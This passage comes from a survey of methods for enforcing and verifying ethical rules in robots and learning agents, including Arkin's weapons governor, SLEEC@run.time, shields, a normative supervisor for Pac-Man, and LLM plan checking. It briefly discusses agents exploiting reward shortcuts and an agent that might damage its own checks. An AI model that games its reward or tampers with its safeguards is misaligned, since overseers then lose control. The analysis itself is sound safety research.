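Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the governor suppressed an attack on enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found and permitted an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill people in the taxi.

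The taxi result depended on a table that set how much collateral damage is acceptable for a target of a given importance, and the researchers made up the table's values for the demonstration. They also assumed that the aircraft could tell combatants from civilians and estimate its own certainty. The scenarios therefore show the constraints working when the system has a correct description of the scene, which is hard to get in a war.

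### Who can overrule the governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a companion program that assigns responsibility. Before a mission, the operator has to read and accept every obligation that could justify firing. The people who write the constraints and those who translate them into code are also responsible for them.

People can also overrule the governor. It takes two authorised people to reverse a refusal to fire, but one operator can immediately cancel permission to fire. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out the power to reverse refusals, so that the system can err only by not firing.

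The design combines the governor's verdict and the override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the verdict, whatever it is. This is risky if the verdict can change. Suppose an operator uses the override to cancel a permission to fire, and the target then moves next to a hospital. The governor now refuses too, and an override still in place would turn this refusal into a permission. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again at that moment. Separate signals for "stop" and "fire despite the refusal" would be safer.

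### When doing nothing does the harm

An aircraft that has suppressed an attack flies on, which is usually the safest outcome. Most robots have no default that is safe in every situation. If a resident collapses while a care robot is vacuuming, a governor can veto the vacuuming, but the veto does not get the resident help. The obligations in Arkin's governor do not solve this problem because they never start an action. The governor checks them only after the controller has proposed an attack, as an extra condition for permitting it.

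Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, address ethical constraints during mission planning. Each goal has three exits: success, final failure, and an approaching violation of an ethical constraint. The third can lead to a different goal or to a human commander, so the vehicle has an alternative when it is not allowed to continue.

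Before the mission, Brutzman and colleagues' software can prove that the vehicles will not violate a constraint, however the mission is carried out. The proof relies on a list of the constraints that each vehicle can recognise it is about to violate. The researchers assume that the vehicles can do this and leave the details to developers. For the care robot, the equivalent assumption would be that it can tell a collapsed resident from one who is lying down to rest.

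### Turning SLEEC rules into actions

SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built for their rehabilitation robot, can make a robot act as well as stop it. It describes the robot and its surroundings using only the facts that matter ethically, and divides the possible states into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies.
- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the respectful region by fulfilling its obligations.
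- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. The robot can end up here if it has no rules, if its rules are incomplete, or if it fails to fulfil an obligation.

A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations would bring it back to the respectful region.

These names can mislead, because a state can count as critical when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, when an authorised doctor asks for a patient's data, the rule about sharing data applies, which makes the state critical. Fulfilling an obligation doesn't always take the robot out of a critical state. After it alerts a nurse to a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia, the patient is still at risk, so the rule still applies. To prevent this, a designer would have to add the fact that the nurse already knows.

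The enforcer runs a loop that engineers call MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge. One of the robot's rules concerns patients who ask for food outside mealtimes. By default, the robot explains why they can't eat yet, but if their glucose is low, it gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. The loop handles a request as follows:

1. The monitor collects the robot's data, including readings from the patient's smartwatch, and converts them into facts such as "glucose is low".
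2. The enforcer analyses these facts and plans a response by running a model of the rules for one step. The result is a set of obligations, here to give the snack and inform the nurse.
3. The executor translates the obligations into tasks that the robot can perform.
4. The robot's own software carries out these tasks ahead of anything else it had planned, once it can safely interrupt what it is doing.

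The model of the rules is an abstract state machine. Its state can hold structured data, and its rules have the form "if this condition is true, make these updates". The snack rule becomes:

- if asksForFood ∧ ¬mealtime ∧ ¬lowGlucose, then explain
- if asksForFood ∧ ¬mealtime ∧ lowGlucose, then give a snack and inform the nurse

The rule's two conditions cannot both hold, so it never produces both responses. But separate SLEEC rules run in parallel and could require incompatible actions, such as opening and closing the door. De Sanctis and colleagues test for such conflicts with random inputs, which can miss a rare combination of facts that a model checker would find. Another tool checks for rules that never apply and for conflicting updates.

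### Replacing the rules during operation

The rules are in a separate file, so the people in charge can upload a new version while the robot is working, without changing the rest of its software. A rehabilitation centre could adapt the rules to a patient's preferences or a new kind of session.

Any such change to the rules makes the earlier analysis out of date. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore intend revised rules to go through formal analysis again before anyone uploads them. Arkin and colleagues are more cautious and let their weapon system adapt its constraints only between missions. The operator must be told of every change before the next mission.

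Replacing rules during operation also causes a problem for obligations already under way. If the robot has five minutes to wake a patient at mealtime and new rules arrive after three, someone needs to have decided beforehand whether the old deadline still applies.

### Testing SLEEC@run.time

The evaluation had separate parts for the rules and the software, and the four expert interviews concerned only the rules. Besides the additions and disagreements described earlier, the interviews led to a revised rule about closing the door for privacy when the room is too warm.

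To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the facts in the rules, and worked out which obligations should follow in each. A small wheeled robot supplied the facts over WiFi to a workstation that ran the enforcer. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in every case.

The delay between a change in the facts and the robot receiving its obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 93 milliseconds. Running the model of the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the rest was communication and other processing. This delay hardly matters for rules with deadlines in minutes, but it could matter for a robot about to collide with someone.

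The researchers also measured how the delay grows with the number of clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. They generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each set. The model's running time grew almost quadratically, so doubling the number of clauses made it about four times as long. With around 300 clauses, the model took up to 300 milliseconds. A set about as large as the biggest published one, which has 39 rules, took only 15 milliseconds, so this growth is not yet a practical problem.

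If the 750 cases were independent, passing all of them gives 95% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than about 0.4% of cases generated the same way. But real situations are not random combinations of facts. The robot also never had to perceive anything, because the test program supplied facts to the enforcer, such as that a patient's glucose was low or that a patient was asleep, and simulated the robot's actions. The result therefore shows that the software follows the rules, but it is no evidence that the robot would notice a patient in trouble or that the rules are good.

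De Sanctis and colleagues also tested the exercise rule on the humanoid robot ARI, which responded correctly to the conditions they set. This prototype did not yet handle time limits, so it could not have carried out the rule about waking a patient within five minutes.

### Which rules an enforcer can guarantee

Computer security has a theory of what such components can achieve. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers a mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation. The mechanism knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next. Schneider proves that it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If P is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run outside it, then P is a safety property if

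σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ₁…σᵢτ ∉ P

In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation τ could make it acceptable. For the rule "Never open the curtains while the resident is undressed", that point is the moment they open. The rule "Eventually help everyone who asks" has no such point, because help could still come however long someone has waited. Under this second rule, there is never a reason to trigger a mechanism that can only halt the robot, and halting it wouldn't help anyone.

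Adding a deadline makes the violation detectable, but doesn't make the rule enforceable by halting the system. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by distinguishing actions the mechanism can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt is enforceable, because the mechanism can block the login. But the mechanism can't enforce a duty to deliver something within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs when the time runs out, and it can't stop time from passing.

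This puts the objection to Arkin's veto in mathematical form. ALMI, the home robot, has one rule of each type. A veto can guarantee that ALMI makes no emergency call for four minutes after someone refuses help, but it can't guarantee a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

An enforcer that can add actions can enforce more rules than one that cannot. Schneider thought that letting the program substitute an acceptable step would not let a mechanism enforce anything more. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that a mechanism that can itself insert and suppress actions can enforce every reasonable safety property and some non-safety properties. The table applies these results to rules for a care robot.

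| Rule | Can a veto guarantee it? | Can an enforcer that adds actions guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make no call for 4 minutes after a refusal | yes | yes |
| Call within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm | no | yes, if the call goes through |
| Eventually help everyone who asks | no | yes, if it can provide the help |
| Treat this patient as you would if she were a man | no | no |

Neither can enforce the last rule, because checking it requires comparing what the robot did with what it would have done in a different run. Schneider makes the same point about secrecy. Whether a program leaks information depends partly on what it would have revealed if the secret had been different, which a mechanism that observes only one run can't determine.

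The conditions in the third column matter more for robots than for computer programs, because an enforcer can't delay physical events such as a fall the way it can delay a payment until the goods have arrived. In SLEEC@run.time, the robot's own software carries out the obligations, so the enforcer can guarantee that the robot receives an instruction to call the nurse, but not that the nurse comes.

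### When every action breaks a rule

Researchers usually want an enforcer to be sound, meaning that the resulting behaviour always complies with the rules, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged. If the rules only prohibit actions, an enforcer that keeps the robot switched off is sound, but it is not transparent because it also blocks permitted actions.

An enforcement mechanism can be sound only if some compliant behaviour exists. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such a mechanism can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except the one that counts everything as a violation, including doing nothing. A robot can end up in the same position partway through a run, with no compliant option left, as ALMI does when its smoke-alarm rule conflicts with its rule about refused help.

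SLEEC@run.time relies on its designers to remove such conflicts beforehand, since its definition of enforceability assumes that the right obligations always exist. If a conflict remains, the model can produce two obligations that the robot can't fulfil together. The enforcer then needs something like the aircraft's ethical policy to decide which violation is worse. The enforcer could instead act earlier, while a compliant action is still available, but this requires predictions, which a mechanism that uses only past events doesn't make.

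### Checking the enforcer

An enforcer is also a program, so it can contain mistakes, but it is usually much simpler than the system it controls and therefore easier to verify. According to Schneider, enforcement also requires that the enforcer receives correct and complete information about the system's steps, that it can control those steps, and that the system cannot tamper with it.

Complete enforcement is difficult because a program can often do the same thing in several ways. A rule against revealing a patient's data does not protect the data if the enforcer checks only what the robot says aloud and the robot can also show the data on its screen. Someone has to find all these routes and make the enforcer check each one against the rule.

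The formal analysis in SLEEC@run.time covers the model of the rules, but not the software that turns sensor data into facts, the server that runs the model, or the software that turns obligations into tasks. The evidence for most of these parts is the 750 test cases, which didn't test the conversion of real sensor data. In the experiment, the enforcer ran on a separate computer, which protects it from faults in the robot. If the connection fails, however, the robot loses the enforcer and has to rely on a safe fallback, if its designers have provided one.

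The checks in Costantini's self-checking agents can inspect an agent's beliefs and goals, which an outside enforcer might not have access to. But an agent that can modify its own program might also damage the checks, so a designer would have to put them where the agent can't change them.

Enforcers can also conflict when used together. Schneider shows that enforcers which only halt a program combine easily, because together they enforce all of their rules. Enforcers that add actions can undo each other's work. For example, one might open the door because the room is too warm while another closes it for privacy. A team that has verified two such enforcers separately would still need to verify them together.

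## Checking systems that learn

An enforcer can restrain a system even if no one understands how it makes decisions. This matters for systems that learn, because they follow a learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions that a program worked out from experience, and have no library of written plans to check.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, worked with a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. It rates each possible move with a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a ghost, and makes the move with the highest rating. Anyone can read the weights, but none of them is a goal, a belief or a rule that a logical property could refer to. Checking every situation is also infeasible, because the maze contains 97 food pellets, each either present or eaten, which gives more than 10²⁹ combinations even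 before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.

Charisi and colleagues thought such black boxes were probably unsuitable for critical systems, even when the learned part handles only low-level tasks. They suggested hybrids that might, for example, use written rules for decisions that could kill someone and learned preferences for decisions about autonomy. In 2017 they knew of no ethical reasoner built this way.

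### The robot that learns a short cut

Researchers usually describe a learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward for each step

A learned policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s. Its value is the expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts π to increase this value.

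Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine from the pharmacy to a ward at night. It must not enter a rest area where patients are asleep. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each minute, with no discounting. The side corridor is sometimes blocked, and the robot then has to detour through the rest area.

| Route | Minutes | Chance of entering the rest area | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
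| Through the rest area | 2 | 100% | 8 |
| Side corridor | 3 | 2% | 7 |
| Lift | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The robot learns to drive through the rest area because the reward doesn't include the rule. The obvious remedy is to subtract a punishment c each time it enters. The routes through the rest area, the side corridor and the lift are then worth 8 − c, 7 − 0.02c and 5. If c is 50, five times the reward for a delivery, the robot takes the side corridor and still disturbs the patients on one trip in fifty. It takes the lift only if c is more than 100. Whoever chooses c is therefore also choosing an acceptable level of risk, probably without knowing what that level is.

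### Shields

A shield removes actions that could lead to a violation and lets the learned policy choose among the rest. Neufeld and colleagues report that Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) and Jansen and colleagues (2020) generate shields automatically from a rule in temporal logic before the agent starts operating.

For a rule that forbids certain states, a strict shield can be computed backwards from the set W of those states. The computation adds to W every state in which every available action has some chance of leading into W, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield then allows action a in state s only if T(s, a, s′) = 0 for every s′ in W.

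In the hospital, this leaves only the lift. The repetition matters when a violation becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens. If a ramp leads down to the rest area and is too steep for the robot to brake on, the repetition adds the ramp to W, and the shield stops the robot at the top.

A strict shield guarantees that the robot never breaks the rule, as long as it starts outside W and the model includes everything that can happen. But if every route carried a tiny risk, the pharmacy would be in W and the shield would allow nothing. A probabilistic shield can avoid this by tolerating a small risk.

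Neufeld and colleagues raise a different objection, that temporal logic cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations. An agent needs these obligations to guide it when it has no permitted actions left.

### A theorem prover in the loop

The normative supervisor replaces the temporal logic with defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can override weaker ones. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues first tried it in 2021, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man collects food and avoids two ghosts, but after eating a power pellet it can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan version forbids eating ghosts, so the rule conflicts with maximizing the score.

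Before each move, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. It translates the state of the game into facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether Pac-Man could eat them.
2. It adds the norms. Some are prohibitions, and others define what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost could end up in the square to the north.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden.
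4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the learned policy picks the one it rates highest among the rest.
5. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each a score, the number of rules it applies minus the number it defeats, and passes on the moves with the highest score.

Unlike a shield, the supervisor needs no model of how the game will develop. The norms are also separate from the learned policy, so people can change them without retraining the agent. In the later experiments, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, and the rare search for a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

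The score in step 5 counts conflicts between norms. The researchers took this idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Counting conflicts treats all norms as equally important, so one serious violation can score better than two trivial ones. The aircraft's ethical policy does not have this weakness.

### What happened in the maze

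In the 2022 experiments, the agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 under each set of norms. The table shows the results for an agent that had learned that eating ghosts raises its score.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
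| Eat no ghosts and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts almost eliminated the behaviour, and Pac-Man still won nearly as often. Neufeld and colleagues examined the supervisor's logs to find out why Pac-Man still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. In nearly every case, Pac-Man was in a passage with an edible ghost on each side, which left it no permitted move. They proved that the only other situation without a permitted move is a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

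That proof covers only the information about the game built into the supervisor, which is slightly incomplete. In an earlier trial, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost after making a move that the supervisor had classified as compliant. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's square at the same moment. The game makes ghosts edible after Pac-Man moves but before it determines which of them gets eaten, and none of the norms accounted for this.

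The number of games also affects how much a test can show. In the 2021 test, the same kind of agent ate no ghosts in 100 games, which Neufeld and colleagues reported as full compliance. The agents had different amounts of training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But an agent that broke the rule in 3% of its games would have about a one in twenty chance of playing 100 games without a violation.

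The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong when a filter doesn't account for the agent's aims. Pac-Man can win without touching a power pellet, but it rarely won when the supervisor kept it off them, partly because the new ban created more places where ghosts could trap it. The learned policy also didn't take the ban into account, so it kept choosing the blocked direction. When its second choice was to stop, Pac-Man sat still until the situation changed or a ghost ate it. In the last row, some of the food was inside the forbidden areas, so winning was impossible.

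Neufeld and colleagues also tried a norm that lifts the ban for the rest of the game once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. The agent committed 55 violations in 1,000 games under this norm, and 57 under a variant that permits eating only ghosts of the same colour. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards taught the agent to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since a rise from 43 to 55 or 57 could easily be chance.

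Finally, they added a duty that applies only after a violation: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They replayed a recorded position in which every move was forbidden, and the supervisor now recommended only stopping. A shield that can only remove unsafe actions could not have recommended any action.

### Putting the norms into training

An agent that knows about the norms while it learns can take them into account when it plans. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore used the supervisor to punish forbidden actions during training instead of filtering them out. The theorem prover checks whether each action the agent takes is forbidden.

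The agent learns two separate estimates for each action: Q₁, the expected total punishment (zero or negative), and Q₂, the expected total game score. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One is a weighted sum. The other puts compliance first. The agent finds the actions with the highest value of min(Q₁, C), where C is a chosen threshold, and takes the one among them with the highest Q₂.

Both methods produced the same optimal behaviour in Pac-Man, and Neufeld reports that the size of the punishment made no difference. The hospital robot example shows why the size need not matter with the second method. With C = 0, the lift has Q₁ = 0 and the side corridor has Q₁ = −0.02c, so the robot chooses the lift for any positive c. With a fixed-weight sum, its choice would still depend on c, as it did before.

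This version lost some of the supervisor's abilities. Because it checked only whether an action was forbidden, it couldn't distinguish a bad action from a worse one or handle duties that arise from violations. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) addresses both problems by counting the violations each action involves. It also introduces a "normative filter", a function that replaces the repeated calls to the theorem prover and, Neufeld reports, makes training much faster. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes an end-to-end pipeline for norms in learning agents.

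An agent that counts violations also needs a way to weigh later ones, since it may have to choose between one violation now and several later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps from now counts for only 0.35 of one now, so an agent that minimised the discounted total would accept two violations then to avoid one now. Discounting is standard in learning, but few people would say that a patient's privacy matters less because the violation happens later.

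### Obligations as limits on a learned policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas connected learned policies to stit logic by translating an MDP into a branching tree of possible futures. They define the agent's duties as whatever is true whenever it maximises expected value.

To check such an obligation, fix the action that the learned policy takes in each state. The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next, so a probabilistic model checker can analyse it. Makarova and Abbas write the content of the obligation in probabilistic computation tree logic. For the hospital robot, it could be:

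P≥0.99( ¬rest_area U ward )

The letter U means "until". The formula requires at least a 99% chance that the robot reaches the ward without entering the rest area on the way.

Deriving duties from rewards implies that the hospital robot ought to drive through the rest area, because its original reward is highest for that short cut. Makarova and Abbas avoid this by using the ordinary reward to represent only the mission and treating the obligation as a constraint. In theory, the obligation comes from a second reward that nobody writes down. They admit that this may be circular, since people might need the logical rule to decide which futures deserve the higher reward.

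Their algorithm searches for the learned policy with the highest value among those that satisfy P≥λ(φ U ψ), where λ is the required probability:

1. Start with a learned policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. Calculate x(s), the probability of achieving φ U ψ from each state s under the current learned policy.
3. Visit a state s. For each action a, calculate Y(s, a), the sum of T(s, a, s′) · x(s′) over all next states s′. Keep the actions for which Y(s, a) ≥ λ. If φ U ψ is already impossible from s, keep them all.
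4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value, if this is an improvement.
5. Continue through the states, updating the calculations, until a complete pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the result always satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change at a single state would improve it. The first part has a gap, because step 3 compares the probability with λ at the state where the action changes, but the constraint applies to the whole trip from the start.

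Suppose λ is 0.99 and the trip has two stretches. The first carries an unavoidable 0.6% risk of a violation. On the second, the robot can take a slow route with no risk or a fast one with a 0.8% risk. The fast route passes the test, because 99.2% is above 99%. But the probability of completing the whole trip without a violation is then 0.994 × 0.992, or about 98.6%, which is too low. Recalculating the probability from the start of the trip before accepting each change would prevent this.

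The experiments used two very small MDPs, so the researchers could find the best answer by trying every possibility. In one with four states, the algorithm found this answer, raising the value from 69.98 to 71.05. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it got stuck at a value of 26.03, although 78.71 was possible. Letting the algorithm sometimes pick an action at random helped it escape. On a harder constraint, which required at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without meeting a hazard, the algorithm found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

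All of this took a fraction of a second but required the exact probabilities of the MDP, which the normative supervisor does not need. Makarova and Abbas also leave conflicts between norms for later work.

### What a 1% limit allows

The formula for the hospital robot allows at most a 1% chance of violation per trip. If the robot makes 20 independent trips a night, the nightly chance of at least one violation can be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over a year, the limit allows an average of 73 violations. To keep the chance of any violation in a year below 1%, the limit per trip would have to be about one in 730,000.

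An agent that maximises reward also gains nothing by staying well below the limit. If the side corridor had a 0.9% risk instead of 2%, the robot would take it on every trip to save two minutes, even though the lift has no risk. Neufeld's second method, which puts compliance first, would still send the robot to the lift.

Makarova and Abbas accept that a threshold can look arbitrary, but they say engineers often derive it from component failure rates and a wider argument about acceptable risk. That argument needs to state the period or number of trips that the threshold covers.

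The calculated risk is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If engineers watched the side corridor on 100 nights and never found it blocked, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing the finished robot avoids relying on the model, but showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1% takes 299 trips without a violation. Showing that it is below one in 730,000 would take more than two million such trips.

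### Plans from language models

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which turns a request in ordinary words into a list of steps. Asked to give a resident her evening tablets, a model might produce this plan:

1. Fetch the tablets.
2. Go to the resident's room.
3. Give her the tablets.
4. Ask the nurse for authorisation.

Each step is reasonable, but the order is wrong. A program can detect this before the robot moves if someone has written the rule in temporal logic:

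□( give_tablets ⇒ authorised )

The checker goes through the plan and tracks whether the nurse has given authorisation. It finds the violation at step 3, and the robot can request another plan from the language model. A single list of steps is far easier to check than a learned policy, because the checker doesn't have to consider every situation the robot could meet. But the result applies only to that plan, so the robot has to run the check again for each new one.

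*Formal Raising*, a proposal by Drechsler and Plump, recommends checks of this kind on actions and tool calls because verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques. It also suggests that a language model could translate policy documents into formal properties. Software would check the properties for faults such as inconsistency and redundancy, and human experts would approve them.

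The experts would have a difficult job. A translator might turn "get authorisation before giving medicine" into ◊authorised, which only requires authorisation at some point. This formula is grammatical, consistent and possible to satisfy, but the faulty plan passes it because the robot does eventually ask the nurse.

*Formal Raising* contains a similar mistake. It says that help must arrive within a set window after the system detects a threat to life. It writes this rule as next_a[1..2](assistance) in the Property Specification Language, a standard notation for checking hardware. There, next_a requires the condition to hold at every step in the window, whereas next_e requires it to hold at one or more steps. As printed, the rule would reject a robot that gave all the necessary help in the first step. The paper doesn't measure how often translations go wrong or how many bad plans a check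 would stop.

### Ethical checks throughout development

Formal Raising proposes using formal checks while a model is developing, as well as when it acts. It builds on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues to teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards. Drechsler and Plump would add explicit properties that a program can check. The results could label training examples, become part of the training objective, or identify difficult cases for later training.

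The central component is a short C program that compares possible actions. Each property has a priority, and the program compares the number of violations at each level, starting from the top, much as the aircraft's agent does. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100), and lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50). The program selects the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for lying to save a life. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the rules don't decide between them, and a teacher can then decide whether to add a property.

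Designers can also mark a property as hard. The program then rejects any action that violates a hard property if another action violates none. In the example list, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not. In the paper's illustration, the program rejects a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience, which seems right. But it would also reject a discriminatory action that was the only way to save someone's life.

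Drechsler and Plump have not tested Formal Raising on a learning system or used it to train one, so there is no evidence yet that it makes a model behave better. The program has only compared actions in scenarios written by hand, with a person deciding in advance which properties each action violates. Even a model trained on correctly labelled examples could make a wrong choice in a new situation, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that keeping hard rules strict during training remains a challenge.

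## What a proof cannot show

The proofs described so far all show that if the model is right, the system obeys its rules. A robot verified this way can still hurt somebody if its sensors give wrong readings, the model leaves something out, or the rules are bad. Verification is also limited because no program can check every other program, and many checks that are possible in theory would take far too long.

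### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

Suppose a model checker has established this property of the unmanned aircraft:

□( B(people_in_field) ⇒ ¬land_in_field )

Whenever the aircraft believes there are people in a field, it doesn't land there. An aircraft with its camera covered would satisfy this property perfectly, because it would never believe there were people anywhere. The public wants a different property:

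□( people_in_field ⇒ ¬land_in_field )

This follows from the first property only with an extra premise, that the aircraft notices people whenever they are there:

□( people_in_field ⇒ B(people_in_field) )

No proof about the agent's program can establish this premise, because it depends on cameras, weather and hedges.

Some invented numbers show how much the premise matters. Suppose the camera misses the people in 2% of occupied fields and never reports people in an empty one. If 10% of fields have people in them, then 90% of all fields are empty and look empty, and another 0.2% look empty but are occupied. An aircraft that picks any field that looks empty will land among people about once in 450 landings. On the day of a festival, when 90% of fields have people in them, 10% of all fields are empty and look empty, and another 1.8% look empty but are occupied. The aircraft will then land among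 people about once in seven landings, although the program, the camera and the proof have not changed.

Someone also has to decide how the system turns a camera image into a belief. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to convert continuous sensor values into the discrete statements that a logic needs. If the image software gives a shape a 40% chance of being a person, a designer who set the threshold at 50% has decided that the aircraft may land there. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, acknowledge a similar weakness in their formal models of three moral theories. The models treat all facts as certain, although people choose and calibrate the sensors that supply them.

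People, too, can make a bad choice because they are mistaken about the facts. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine someone who sees a villain trying to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where men are working. The only way to stop her is to shoot. The shooter doesn't know that the switch has rusted and won't move, and so injures her needlessly. Better moral reasoning would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about the switch.

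In Dennis and Fisher's proposed 2018 architecture, several "evidential reasoners" each gather evidence about one ethical concern, and an "arbiter" uses that evidence to choose an action. Engineers can then prove that the arbiter follows its rules and separately test how accurate each reasoner is. For the aircraft, they would need to measure how often the camera misses people. As the festival example shows, they would also need to know how often people are in fields in the area where the aircraft will fly.

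### What the model leaves out

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the term "program verification" confuses an algorithm with a running program. An algorithm is an abstract structure, and a running program is a physical process. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof derives its conclusion from axioms.
2. Axioms about an abstract machine are true by definition.
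3. Axioms about a physical machine are true only if the machine really behaves that way. Observation can support this but cannot prove it.
4. So a proof about a physical machine is never more certain than the evidence for its axioms.

Fetzer concluded that no proof can completely guarantee how a machine will perform. This is correct, but it leaves open how much a proof improves reliability in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) provides some evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test many compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, and reported more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof covering most of its translation steps, and in those steps they did not find the kind of error they found in every other compiler. One fault they found in CompCert came from its formal description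 of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. The proof seems to have removed a class of errors, but this fault was of the kind Fetzer described.

A robot's surroundings are much harder to describe than a processor. Bonnemains and colleagues note that no list of facts about a situation can be exhaustive. They include only the facts that the agent's decision changes and the consequences for the people and goods involved in the dilemma. Charisi and colleagues write that an algorithm for ethical decisions has to specify every possible scenario. If a proof also required this, nobody could prove anything about a robot in an ordinary home.

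AJPF can try an agent's perceptions in combinations that nobody has imagined, so a proof does not need a list of scenarios. But it can try only perceptions that the researcher has named. For example, if a care robot has no symbol for a wet floor, none of the combinations will include a wet floor.

A monitor can check the proof's assumptions while the robot is operating. If the proof assumes that people walk no faster than 2 metres per second, the monitor can stop the robot when somebody runs. It can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that the floor is dry.

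### Approved rules and disputed answers

Even an agent with accurate beliefs and a good model can follow bad rules. Supporters of explicit rules sometimes argue that the people affected can read and approve the rules, which would make the system "correct by construction". Dennis and Fisher reject this argument, citing the smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Every line of its model looked reasonable, and even its designers did not foresee this result.

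People who approve a set of rules have usually not seen everything the rules imply. A page of rules about ten yes-or-no facts can determine what a robot does in 1,024 situations, and a reader will probably picture only a few of them. This is another reason to check rules against particular scenarios.

Dennis and Fisher add that careful consultation beforehand isn't always possible, because a robot may learn its users' priorities only after it enters service. They suggest such a robot could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios and report any preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. For example, a robot that had learned to put a tidy room ahead of a resident's safety would fail a scenario in which the resident falls.

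This works only for scenarios with an agreed answer. Bonnemains and colleagues devised one without such an answer. A military drone can either continue its mission or put itself in the way of a threat to civilians, which would save them but destroy the drone. They applied their models of three moral theories:

| Decision | Utilitarian ethics | Deontological ethics | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
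| Protect the civilians | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

Double effect forbids the rescue because the drone's destruction counts as a harm and is the means of saving the civilians. Whether it allows the drone to continue depends on a technical choice about how to weigh benefits against harms. If each harm needs only one benefit important enough to justify it, continuing is allowed, because the mission's strategic benefit justifies the civilians' deaths. If every benefit has to be important enough to justify some harm, continuing is forbidden, because saving the drone is a benefit that does not justify the deaths.

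A drone proved to follow the utilitarian model would therefore protect the civilians, and one proved to follow double effect would not.

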